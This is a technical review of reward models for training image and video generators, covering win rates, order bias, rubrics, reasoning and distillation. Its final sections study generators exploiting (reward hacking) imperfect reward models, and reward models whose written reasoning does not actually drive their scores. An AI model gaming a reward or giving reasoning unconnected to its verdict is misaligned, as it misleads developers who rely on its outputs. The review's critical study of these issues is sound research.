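$$w_i=\frac{\text{comparisons won by image } i}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of images in the group. Each image is a reference for the others, so the references improve along with the generator.

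They trained FLUX.1-dev in several ways and tested each version on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets the one to five requirements in its prompt, and its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
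| Win rates calculated from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

UnifiedReward rates each image separately. Converting its ratings into win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while switching to UnifiedReward-Think, which compares images directly, added 5.1. But UnifiedReward-Think also writes out its reasoning, which may account for some of the larger gain.

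Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the win rates themselves do the most to stabilise training. In their sample images, training on UnifiedReward's ratings made pictures unnaturally dark, but training on win rates calculated from the same ratings largely prevented this. They attribute the problem to GRPO's normalisation, which turns tiny differences between scores into large advantages.

Win rates don't remove that problem. Four images that score 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to the same advantages as the raw scores. But win rates do reduce the influence of outliers. If one of eight images scores 0.6 and the other seven score almost exactly 0.5, the outlier's advantage is about 2.6 with raw scores and about 1.5 with win rates, as long as the comparisons form a consistent ranking. This limits how hard training can push towards one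 image that the reward model overrates.

The paper also lists a wider spread of rewards as a benefit of win rates. But any consistent ranking of eight images produces the same spread, even if the ranking is wrong.

Random errors did little damage. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, FLUX still scored 67.9 on UniGenBench and 70.1 on GenEval. Each image takes part in seven comparisons, so random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent bias towards dark or glossy images would not.

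### Order bias and the cost of comparisons

A model that compares two images may favour whichever comes first or second. Let $\Delta$ be how much better the second image is, in log-odds, and $b$ the model's bias towards the second position. Then

$$P(\text{second is better})=\sigma(\Delta+b)$$

If $\Delta=0.2$ and $b=-0.5$, the second image is slightly better but gets a probability of only 43%. After a swap, the other image is second and gets $\sigma(-0.2-0.5)$, or 33%, so the image shown first wins in both orders. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first and halving the result gives $(-0.3+0.7)/2=0.2$, the true difference. This correction works if the bias is the same for every pair, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

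Order bias should do little harm when Wu and colleagues' reward model is used to train a generator, because the reference always comes first. A constant bias shifts the log-odds of every new image by the same amount, so the images keep the same ranking, though the gradient can become weaker or stronger. The bias could do more harm when the reward model chooses references, because candidates must appear in both positions. Wu and colleagues report no test of this.

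Win rates are more vulnerable to position bias. In *Pref-GRPO*'s timing test, a training step with four groups of eight images takes 112 comparisons. Each group has 28 pairs, so the reward model compares each pair once, in only one order. If the images were always shown in their group order, a bias towards the first position would favour the group's first image in all seven of its comparisons. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise that averages out over many prompts, but it can still distort the ranking within any one group.

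Biased training data can cause this problem. In the image-editing data that Kan and colleagues used for RubricRM, the first candidate was preferred in 55.7% of pairs, so a model could score slightly above chance by always choosing the first image. Their text-to-image data was closer to even, at 51.6%.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, but computing time grew more slowly because a server can process many comparisons in parallel.

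| Images per group | Separate ratings per step | Time | Comparisons per step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

Judging each pair in both orders would raise the number of comparisons to 224 and 960. Comparing each new image with one fixed reference, as in *RewardDance*, requires only 32 and 64 comparisons.

### Criteria written for each prompt

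Wu and colleagues' printed instruction lists general criteria that could apply to almost any prompt. UnifiedReward-Flex, from a team that overlaps with *Pref-GRPO*'s, writes its own criteria. It always judges images on prompt match, visual quality and beauty, but chooses more specific criteria under each of these headings and can add new headings. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it added "Narrative & Interaction" to check whether the picture shows a healing scene or just two figures. It picks a winner under each heading and then an overall winner.

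Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with this model and several others as the reward. The UniGenBench scores here come from a different automatic judge than those in *Pref-GRPO*, so they differ slightly for the same generator.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 | 48.6 | – |
| HPSv3 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 46.5 | 103 |
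| UnifiedReward | 60.9 | 66.3 | 49.1 | 109 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.9 | 68.2 | 50.1 | 124 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 74.0 | 69.6 | 51.4 | 143 |

UnifiedReward-Think is the natural comparison for Flex because it also reasons in writing but follows a fixed list of criteria. Flex led it by 5.1 points on UniGenBench, but by only 1.4 on GenEval and 1.3 on T2I-CompBench, another test of how well images follow prompts. The training prompts came from an expanded version of UniGenBench, so the smaller leads are a better indication of how Flex would compare in other uses. Flex also started as a copy of UnifiedReward-Think and had two more stages of training, which could have made it a better judge even with a fixed list.

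Wang and colleagues also tested which verdicts the gain depends on. When they computed the reward from the overall verdict alone, the UniGenBench score fell from 74.0 to 71.1, which removed more than half of the lead over UnifiedReward-Think. When they used only the verdicts under the three standard headings, the score was 73.4. Headings that the model adds itself affect the reward only through the overall verdict, so they can't have contributed much. The gain may come from the specific criteria under the standard headings, or just from counting several verdicts per comparison instead of one.

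The UniGenBench gain was also much smaller on a stronger generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, which rose from 78.9 to 81.5. However, its T2I-CompBench score rose by 4.9 points, more than FLUX.1-dev's did.

For video, the team tuned Wan2.1, an open 14-billion-parameter generator, and tested it on VBench, a set of automatic measures. The overall score rose from 80.8 to 83.1. The score for movement rose from 58.6 to 70.8 with Flex, barely changed with UnifiedReward-Think (58.3) and fell to 41.6 with VideoReward, a regressive model. A reward model that mostly checks for visible flaws may favour videos with little action, and criteria about action could counteract this. Each training step took 336 seconds with Flex, 328 with UnifiedReward-Think and 285 with VideoReward.

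Kan and colleagues ran a more controlled test with RubricRM, which writes a rubric of weighted criteria, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and adds up the weighted scores. One training example has the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot". The rubric gives 40% of the weight to the camera angle, 30% to the theme and 30% to correct structure. Image A gets 1, 4 and 0, for a weighted total of 1.6, and image B gets 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 2.5. Different weights can change which image wins. If the theme had counted for 60% and the other two criteria for 20% each, A would have won by 2.6 to 2.2.

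In the test, one version of each model learned to write rubrics and assessments, and the other learned only which image people preferred. Both versions used the same backbones and preference pairs. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Test | 4B, labels only | 4B, rubrics | 9B, labels only | 9B, rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, images | 65.1 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
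| GenAI-Bench, images | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| GenAI-Bench, rechecked labels | 77.8 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | 69.2 | 71.5 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| EditReward's editing test | 39.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| EditScore's editing test | 85.4 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

Rubrics helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. On Multimodal RewardBench 2's text-to-image pairs, training the 9B model on labels alone didn't improve on the untuned model, which scored between 66% and 67%. This is good evidence that something in the rubric training helps. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the rubrics and an assessment of every image, so the model learned from far more information than a preference label contains. A third version, trained on Gemini's assessments without rubrics, would separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the assessments. Kan and colleagues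 didn't use either the rubric-trained or the label-only model to train a generator.

Rubrics can vary even when the prompt stays the same. The team had RubricRM write five rubrics for each text-to-image prompt in Multimodal RewardBench 2. On their measure of similarity, criteria for the same prompt scored 0.76, compared with 0.60 for different prompts of the same type and 0.56 for prompts of different types. The weights of matching criteria differed by about 0.10 on average, which is a large difference when a typical rubric has four criteria. A model that writes a new rubric for every pair in a group of eight images may therefore judge the same image by different standards.

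*RubricRL* (2025) avoids this by having OpenAI's o4-mini write a pool of criteria once per prompt. The model then marks each image 1 or 0 on every criterion, and the average is the reward. It never compares one image with another, so the order of the images can't matter. However, the score is coarser. Ten criteria allow only 11 different values, so several images in a group may tie.

### Putting the guidance into training instead

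Some reward models do well without any instructions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, built one that receives only the prompt and the image. Their 4.2B version ordered 66.1% of MJ-Bench's alignment pairs correctly. EvalAlign, a 13B model that follows detailed scoring instructions, ordered 64.6% correctly with ties excluded, but only 11.7% when ties counted as errors, because it so often gave both images the same rating. It also took 7.0 seconds per evaluation, compared with 0.35 for the 4.2B model.

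The two models differ in backbone, data and output, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of instructions. Zhou and colleagues also train a separate small set of added weights for each quality, such as alignment or safety. These weights determine which quality the model judges, which would otherwise be specified in the instructions.

In Jin and colleagues' Z-Reward study, an untuned 27B model given only a scoring prompt agreed with human preferences on 74.4% of pairs in the test set, and an untuned 9B model agreed on 65.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on human scores, without written reasoning, raised these figures to 81.4% and 74.6%. Fine-tuning therefore improved the 9B model about as much as tripling its size would have.

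The human annotators in that study had much more to go on than a prompt. Their guide covers four qualities, with five score levels for each and 15 to 20 example images per level. They also compared images made from the same prompt and moved scores up or down by half a point, which a model that sees one image at a time can't do. At 1,024 tokens per image, the examples alone would fill

$$4\times5\times15\times1024=307{,}200$$

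tokens of the reward model's input, or 409,600 with 20 images per level. Jin and colleagues conclude that the guide is too long to include, and they train the model on the resulting scores instead. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does something similar with comparisons, using preference pairs in training to improve a model that later scores images one at a time.

The calculation rules out using the full guide, but not a smaller set of examples. Z-Reward scores one quality at a time, so it would need only the examples for that quality, which would take 76,800 tokens. Using one image per score level would reduce this to 5,120 tokens, about as many as five ordinary images. Jin and colleagues didn't test this shorter version, so it's unclear how much of the annotators' guidance a few well-chosen examples could replace.

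## Does reasoning help a reward model score?

Developers in this research use reasoning in three ways. They train a reward model on written explanations, have it write out its reasoning before each verdict, or train it to copy the scores of a larger model that reasons. The evidence is better for training on explanations and for copying scores than for writing out reasoning every time. For example, training Wu and colleagues' reward model on explanations raised Seedream's alignment score from 81.6 to 83.6, although the reward model writes nothing before its verdict.

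### Explanations as training data

Wu and colleagues took their explanations from SEED-VL 1.5, a stronger VLM, and arranged them in two formats, verdict-first and explanation-first. They used the verdict-first format to train the generator, and in that format the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. The 2-point gain is therefore evidence that explanations are useful training data, not that longer reasoning improves a reward model's scoring.

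The two-point gain is about five of the 240 test prompts, and Wu and colleagues ran this test only on Seedream. For comparison, going from 8B to 26B parameters added 3.2 points. The explanations also include some of what SEED-VL detects in the images, which a preference label doesn't contain, so the gain may come as much from a better teacher as from reasoning.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, tested this kind of training more thoroughly on image editing. Their model has a scoring layer and a separate text output. During training it learns to rank pairs of edited images and to predict an explanation that GPT-5 wrote, with the combined loss

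$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},\qquad \alpha=0.7$$

When the model scores an image, only the scoring layer runs. Every version in the table was trained on the same 200,000 samples and the same preference labels. The last column shows the improvement on GEdit-Bench from using the reward model to train OmniGen2 as an editor.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench 2 (%) | Gain on GEdit-Bench |
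|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 | +0.82 |
| Captions without any judgement | 82.3 | 67.1 | +0.89 |
| Explanations of other samples | 68.3 | 59.2 | +0.49 |
| Explanations, human score hidden from GPT-5 | 84.0 | 68.2 | – |
| Explanations, human score shown to GPT-5 | 85.1 | 69.3 | +1.00 |

Training on plain captions produced about half of the accuracy gain, so part of the benefit comes from learning to describe images rather than judge them. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched the images, accuracy fell well below that of the model trained without any text. This drop may overstate how much matching matters, because with $\alpha=0.7$ the mismatched text dominated the training loss.

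GPT-5's explanations worked nearly as well when they were written without the human score, so they weren't helping mainly by repeating the label. The reward model also wasn't simply copying a better judge, since GPT-5 scored only 75.5% on EditReward-Bench, less than the reward model trained without explanations.

Yang and colleagues also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's internal features vary. It rose from 47 without text to 79 with captions and 92 with explanations. They argue that text stops the model from relying on a few superficial cues. But captions produced 71% of the rise in effective rank and only about half of the gain in accuracy, so accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to effective rank.

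### Writing out the reasoning before each verdict

The cleanest way to test whether reasoning helps at scoring time is to run the same trained model with and without it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on UnifiedReward-Think in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The model compares two images or videos by writing out scores for each on several qualities, then adds up the scores and picks a winner.

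They started from UnifiedReward, which answers directly or with brief comments, and trained it in three stages. First, it learned to imitate about 5,000 GPT-4o explanations that had reached the right answer. Then it wrote its own reasoning for a much larger set of examples, and they trained it on the attempts that ended in the right answer. Finally, they used GRPO on the examples it got wrong, rewarding the correct format and the correct answer. The table gives preference accuracy in percent, excluding ties.

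| Version | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| GRPO on answers alone | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After training on its own correct reasoning | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO, with reasoning | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| The same final model, answering directly | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |

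Writing out the reasoning added only 0.6 or 0.7 points on each test. On GenAI-Bench's videos, the final model scored 5.1 points higher than UnifiedReward with written reasoning and 4.4 points higher without it. The model had apparently already learned most of what it could from the reasoning. Results were similar when it judged answers to questions about images, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.1% without written reasoning and to 73.8% with it.

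The version that learned from answers alone improved much less, which Wang and colleagues take as proof that the model needs to learn the reasoning process. The comparison is uneven because this version skipped the first two stages. GRPO also gets little training signal when each output is a choice between two answers, because all the answers in a group will often agree. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same preference labels would be a fairer baseline.

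Training the model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations lowered its accuracy on all three tests by 1.9 to 2.5 points, even though the team had removed every explanation with a wrong answer. The model had learned to copy the form of reasoning without yet reasoning well.

In *Pref-GRPO*, training FLUX with UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons worked much better than training it with UnifiedReward's separate ratings. If reasoning at scoring time adds less than a point of accuracy, most of that advantage probably came from the comparisons or from UnifiedReward-Think's extra training. Training FLUX with UnifiedReward-Think's direct answers, given without reasoning, would show whether this is right.

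In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an 8B reward model that writes a critique of how well an image follows the prompt, its visual quality and any text it contains. To get training data, they showed a 32B VLM two images along with the human preference and asked it to justify that preference. They then gave the 32B model its own explanations without the preference, and kept the roughly 72% from which it could recover the preference. The 8B model learned to write such explanations without seeing the preference first.

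| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2, images (%) | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing (%) | GenAI-Bench, images (%) | GenAI-Bench, editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 8B | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Untuned 32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| 8B, plain imitation of the 32B model | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards 8B | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

The 8B model matched or beat its 32B teacher on all four tests. Plain imitation of the teacher, without the human preferences, did far worse and lowered accuracy on the first test. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to their way of producing explanations, not to access to a larger teacher. But their method also uses human preferences, which could account for much of the difference. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require a third 8B model trained on the same preferences without explanations, like the labels-only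 control that Kan and colleagues used for RubricRM.

RationalRewards, an 8B model, also beat the untuned 32B model as a reward for training generators. FLUX.1-dev's score on UniGenBench++, a test of following prompts, rose from 61.0 to 70.3 with RationalRewards and to 66.5 with the 32B model. Qwen-Image's score rose from 78.4 to 82.6 with RationalRewards and to 80.2 with the 32B model. Both reward models write critiques, so this comparison shows the value of RationalRewards' training, not of reasoning itself.

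A written critique can guide changes to the prompt, which a score alone can't do. If RationalRewards gives an image less than 3 out of 4 on any quality, it rewrites the prompt to fix the problem and the generator makes a new image. The editor FLUX.1 Kontext scored 3.52 out of 5 on ImgEdit-Bench, an editing test, compared with 3.84 after reinforcement learning and 4.01 with rewritten prompts. It's unclear whether the 4.01 also required reinforcement learning, because Wang and colleagues describe prompt rewriting both as an alternative to that training and as an addition to it.

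*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model to write an analysis of a video and then rate its visual quality, match with the prompt and physical plausibility from 1 to 5. The model gave the same rating as humans 44% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. In the paper's ablations, training the model to imitate written analyses and then applying GRPO worked best. *GRADEO* (2025) reports that training another video evaluator to output only a score didn't improve its agreement with human ratings, and that leaving out the step in which it describes the video reduced agreement substantially.

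### Z-Reward: reasoning in the teacher, direct scores from the student

Jin and colleagues at Alibaba used reasoning in a large teacher model and then trained a smaller student to predict the teacher's scores without it. Both models give each image a probability for every possible score, and the reward is the average weighted by those probabilities:

$$\mu=\sum_s s\,q(s)$$

Suppose a reward model gives one image a 30% probability of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 5, and gives another 10%, 60% and 30%. The averages are 3.8 and 4.2, but the most likely score is 4 for both. If only the most likely score were used, GRPO would get no training signal from the difference between the images. In Jin and colleagues' tests, using the average instead of the written score improved preference accuracy for both reinforcement learning methods they tried.

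*VideoScore2* also uses the probabilities of score tokens, but its published formula multiplies the most likely score by that score's probability. A video with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 would get 2.4, less than the 3.0 for a video that is certain to be a 3. An average weighted by probability would give the first video 4.4.

Jin and colleagues had one human score for most training images, so the probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty rather than measured disagreement between people. The model can learn this uncertainty from similar images that received different scores.

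**The teacher.** Each training example for the 27B teacher has two images for one prompt, with human scores $\hat s_w$ and $\hat s_l$. The teacher writes several lines of reasoning for each image, and each leads to its own probabilities and average score. GRPO then rewards reasoning that leads to an accurate score and an accurate gap between the two images. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rewards are

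$$r_{\text{score}}=1-\frac{|\mu-\hat s|}{4},\qquad r_{\text{gap}}=1-\frac{|(\mu_w-\mu_l)-(\hat s_w-\hat s_l)|}{4}$$

and the gap reward averages over the teacher's samples for the other image. If people gave the images 4 and 3 and the teacher's scores are 3.8 and 3.4, the score rewards are 0.95 and 0.90. The gap is 0.4 instead of 1, so the gap reward is 0.85.

With GRPO alone, the teacher would have to find the right scale by trial and error. Jin and colleagues' method, Group-wise Direct Score Optimization (GDSO), adds two ordinary losses, one that raises the probability of the human score and one that reduces the error in the gap.

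**The student.** The 9B student sees the image $x$, the prompt $y$ and the quality $d$ that it should judge, but not the teacher's reasoning $\rho$. It learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_{\text{teacher}}(s\mid x,y,d,\rho)\,\|\,q_{\text{student}}(s\mid x,y,d)\big)$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The teacher may judge an image differently depending on the reasoning it happens to write. If one line of reasoning gives a 4 a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%, the student's loss over the two is lowest at 70%. The student can therefore learn something close to an average over many runs of the teacher, while the teacher itself relies on one run at a time. Averaging four ratings noticeably improved Luo and colleagues' EditScore models, so this may be part of why the student does so well.

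The table gives preference accuracy on Jin and colleagues' own test set.

| Training | Writes reasoning before scoring | 27B (%) | 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human scores | No | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| RewardDance-style | No | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| GDSO | Yes | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Distillation from the 27B GDSO model | No | – | 88.6 |

Plain reasoning training with GRPO beat the RewardDance-style baseline at 27B but not at 9B. Jin and colleagues suggest that the 9B model reasons too poorly to improve much by exploring on its own. The baseline also learned from explanations by Qwen3.6-Max, a stronger model, while GRPO started with only a prompt. Those explanations may have helped the 9B model more than the 27B model.

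The reversal at 9B is tentative, because GRPO trailed the baseline by 1.1 points on preference accuracy but led on the study's other three measures. Its scores correlated better with human scores, and it correctly ordered 90.8% of clearly different pairs, compared with 89.7% for the baseline. At 27B, GRPO led on all four measures.

The distilled 9B model also beat the 27B model trained as in RewardDance by 4.4 points, so the training method mattered more here than a threefold difference in size. Size still helped, because the distilled model learned from a 27B teacher. A 9B model trained directly with GDSO reached only 84.0%, 4.7 points below the distilled model. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of a large reward model without running it to score every image.

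Copying the teacher's scores also worked better than copying its reasoning. In another version, the 9B student generated its own reasoning, and the teacher provided feedback on whether it would have generated each token. That student reached 83.1%, 5.5 points below the student that learned only the scores.

These results don't show how much the teacher's reasoning contributed. At 27B, the two direct losses in GDSO added 3.5 points to GRPO, and they could also help a model that doesn't reason. Training a 27B model with those losses but no reasoning, then distilling it into the same 9B student, would show how much of the 88.6% depends on reasoning.

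Alibaba reimplemented the RewardDance-style baseline itself, using a different backbone and different explanations from Wu and colleagues. The training and test scores come from the same internal annotation process, which may favour methods that fit numerical scores closely. The ranking of the methods could therefore change on public data.

The student was the only reward model Jin and colleagues used to train a generator, with a version of ReFL extended to earlier denoising steps. On 400 new prompts, human raters preferred the tuned generator to the untuned one by a GSB score of +41.3%, which would mean about 165 more wins than losses with one judgement per prompt. This shows that the student works as a reward, but not that its higher accuracy produced better images, because they didn't compare generators trained with the RewardDance-style model or the teacher.

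### Reasoning that doesn't determine the score

A reward model can write a sensible analysis and still base its score on something else. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their teacher model. GDSO's direct losses train the score itself, so the model can improve by predicting the score directly from the image, without using the analysis it has just written. Jin and colleagues believe this happens in a minority of cases but give no figure.

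A correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that it validates the reasoning in UnifiedReward-Think, because the written scores must add up to the verdict. But with two possible answers, random scores would pick the right image about half the time, and training would reinforce those attempts too.

The filter in *RationalRewards* has a similar weakness. The published prompt for the check contains the explanation but no images, so an invented flaw would pass as long as it counted against the image that people rejected.

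RationalRewards also gives some scores before justifying them. Its template for comparing two images puts each justification before the scores, but its templates for a single image, the format that training a generator requires, put each rating before its justification. When the model rates a quality, it can still draw on its opening remarks about the prompt and on what it wrote about earlier qualities. But as in Wu and colleagues' verdict-first format, a justification can't influence a rating that comes before it.

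The training data can also contain reasoning edited to fit the score. For *VideoScore2*, annotators rated each video and left short comments. Claude Sonnet 4 then expanded the comments into full analyses and gave its own ratings without seeing the human ones. In a sample of 14,853 ratings, Claude's matched the human rating 32% of the time and differed by one point 52% of the time. When the difference was one point, *VideoScore2* kept the human rating and used GPT-5-mini to edit the analysis to match, for example by changing a "slight" blur to a "noticeable" one. These edits make the examples consistent, but they also teach the model to choose words that suit a score.

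*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning from scoring in a video reward model called DeScore. The model writes its reasoning, then a special token gathers information from the video, the prompt and the reasoning for a scoring layer. When a model instead writes the score at the end of its output, GRPO rewards or penalises the whole text and doesn't separate errors in the reasoning from errors in the score. DeScore trains the reasoning with GRPO and the score with the Bradley-Terry loss.

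DeScore also hides the reasoning at random early in training, so that the scoring layer learns to use the video directly. This design lets a developer test whether the reasoning matters by scoring each video with its own reasoning, with none, and with another video's reasoning. If accuracy hardly changed, the reasoning would be contributing little to the scoring.

### What reasoning costs

In Jin and colleagues' study, reasoning models generated about 750 tokens per score, while the distilled student needed one. At those rates, the 576 scores in one of Luo and colleagues' training steps would take 432,000 tokens with reasoning and 576 with the student. DeScore could generate even more tokens per score, because its training gives the maximum reward for length only at 2,000 tokens or more.

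Total computation grows much less than 750-fold because the model also has to process the image. Jin and colleagues estimate that an image takes 1,024 tokens, so adding 750 tokens of reasoning increases the number of tokens processed by about 70%. Delay is the larger drawback, because a model can process an image's tokens in parallel but has to generate its reasoning one token at a time.

How much reasoning slows training depends on the rest of the system. In the experiments with UnifiedReward-Flex, a training step for FLUX took only 14% longer with UnifiedReward-Think than with UnifiedReward, because generating images and updating the generator took most of the time. That comparison doesn't account for hardware set aside for the reward model. Training with RationalRewards used 8 of the 16 A100 processors solely to run the reward model.

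Written reasoning is also hard to use with ReFL, because a gradient can't pass through the text back to the image. A developer could hold the text fixed and use only the direct path from the image to the score, but the gradient would then leave out any effect of the image on the reasoning. Wu and colleagues' reward model and the Z-Reward student avoid this problem because both produce a score before writing anything. The student's teacher still has to write its 750 tokens, but only while the student is being trained, not every time the generator makes an image.

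## Are larger reward models harder to exploit?

Wu and colleagues claim that larger reward models are harder to exploit, and even that they have resolved reward hacking, but their evidence is indirect. Late in training, the scores from their larger reward models still varied widely, which they take as a sign that the generator had not been exploiting the reward. Scores can vary for other reasons, though. The most direct evidence that size helps comes from language models.

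### The argument from reward variance

While tuning Seedream and Seedance with ReFL, Wu and colleagues measured how much the reward varied within a sliding window of 1,000 training iterations. Late in training, the variation almost disappeared with the 1B and 2B reward models but stayed large with the 26B model, and late variance rose with each increase in size. They interpret low variance as mode collapse, where the generator settles on a narrow set of outputs that score well. High variance would then mean that it is still producing varied outputs, so they conclude that larger reward models resist hacking better.

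The curves do show more variance with larger models. The difficulty is in getting from variance to diversity. A window of 1,000 iterations covers many prompts, so its variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid y)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_y\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid y]\big)$$

The first term is the average spread among images made from the same prompt $y$, and the second is the spread between prompts. If a generator collapsed completely and made exactly one image for each prompt, the first term would be zero, but the total could still be large because some prompts are harder than others.

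Low variance doesn't prove collapse either. If a prompt asks for four dogs and every image shows four dogs in a different scene, an alignment reward may give all the images nearly the same score.

The reward here is the probability of "yes", so its variance also depends on how confident the reward model is. Suppose one reward model gives three images logits (log-odds of "yes") of 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same images logits of 0, 1 and 2.

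| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 3, 4, 5 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.017 |
| Logits 0, 1, 2 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.157 |

Both models rank the images identically, with the same gaps between logits, but the probabilities in the second row spread about nine times more, and their variance is about 83 times larger. Because the images are the same, this difference comes from calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, rather than from diversity. An overconfident small model could therefore show low variance even when the generator is still producing varied images.

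The choice of reference can have the same effect. If a larger model picks better references, new images beat them less easily, the logits fall towards zero, and the variance rises.

Progress in training can lower the variance too. A reward between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ can't have a variance above $m(1-m)$. At a mean of 0.7, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.46, but at 0.98 it can't exceed 0.14. The rewards of a generator that nearly always beats its reference will therefore vary little, whether it wins by making better images or by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

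At the other extreme, a reward model that ignored the images and randomly scored half of them 0 and the other half 1 would have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible. High variance can therefore come from a bad reward model as well as a good one.

Wu and colleagues also compare a regressive and a generative reward model, both with 2 billion parameters, and find more variance with the generative one. This comparison is even harder to interpret because a regressive model's scores have no fixed scale. Doubling every score would quadruple the variance without changing any ranking.

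Even a direct measure of diversity would not show whether the generator was exploiting the reward. FLUX's "oily" images, which came from training on HPSv2 alone, could differ in subject and composition and still share the same flaw. The higher human ratings with larger reward models fit Wu and colleagues' conclusion, but they would also fit a simpler one, that larger models give more accurate feedback and training stopped before any of the generators had exploited the reward enough to do much damage.

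A direct test would track the reward alongside independent human ratings. The developer would save the generator at regular intervals and have people rate images from each version without seeing the reward. If the average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.9 while human ratings went from 70 to 80 to 76, the generator would be exploiting the reward by the last stage, whatever the variance. To measure diversity, the developer would generate many images for each of a fixed set of prompts and compare them using a network unrelated to the reward model.

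The developer would have to continue each run until the ratings fell, or at least long past the usual stopping point, to see whether larger reward models delay the fall or make it smaller. Wu and colleagues report human ratings for the finished generators, but those ratings can't show whether an earlier version was better.

### High variance as a stronger training signal

Variance may matter for a different reason. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how it affects the speed of training in language models. They define it separately for each prompt, as the variance of the reward over the outputs that the model currently produces. This equals half the average squared difference between two such outputs:

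$$\mathrm{Var}(r\mid y)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x',y))^2\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two independent outputs for the prompt $y$. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, while variance depends on how far apart the scores are.

They prove that if the variance is low at the start of training, the model must improve slowly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

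$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer, other things being equal. The same limit applies to improvement in true quality. The reason is that when all likely outputs score about the same, small changes to the model hardly change its average reward. The gradient is therefore close to zero, and Razin and colleagues show that it can't grow quickly either.

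A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training than an inaccurate one. A proof for a simplified model, with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, shows that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while a very inaccurate reward with more variance raises true quality faster. This can happen because an inaccurate reward can still give a high score to one excellent output that the model can easily learn to produce. In the accompanying experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward sometimes worked better than training on the true one because the substitute had more variance.

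On this account, Wu and colleagues' larger reward models may have kept giving the generator a useful training signal after the smaller ones had stopped. That would help explain the better final images, but it wouldn't show that the reward was harder to exploit. Razin and colleagues link hacking to low accuracy, not low variance. High variance could even speed up hacking, since a reward that gives the wrong images much higher scores pushes the generator more strongly to produce them.

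Razin and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly to image generators. It covers language models trained with policy gradients, a family of methods that includes GRPO, while Wu and colleagues used ReFL. It also concerns the variance of rewards for each prompt at the start of training. The reward scales differ too, since Razin and colleagues normalise rewards in their experiments so that variance reflects how well the reward separates outputs, while Wu and colleagues' curves show raw probabilities.

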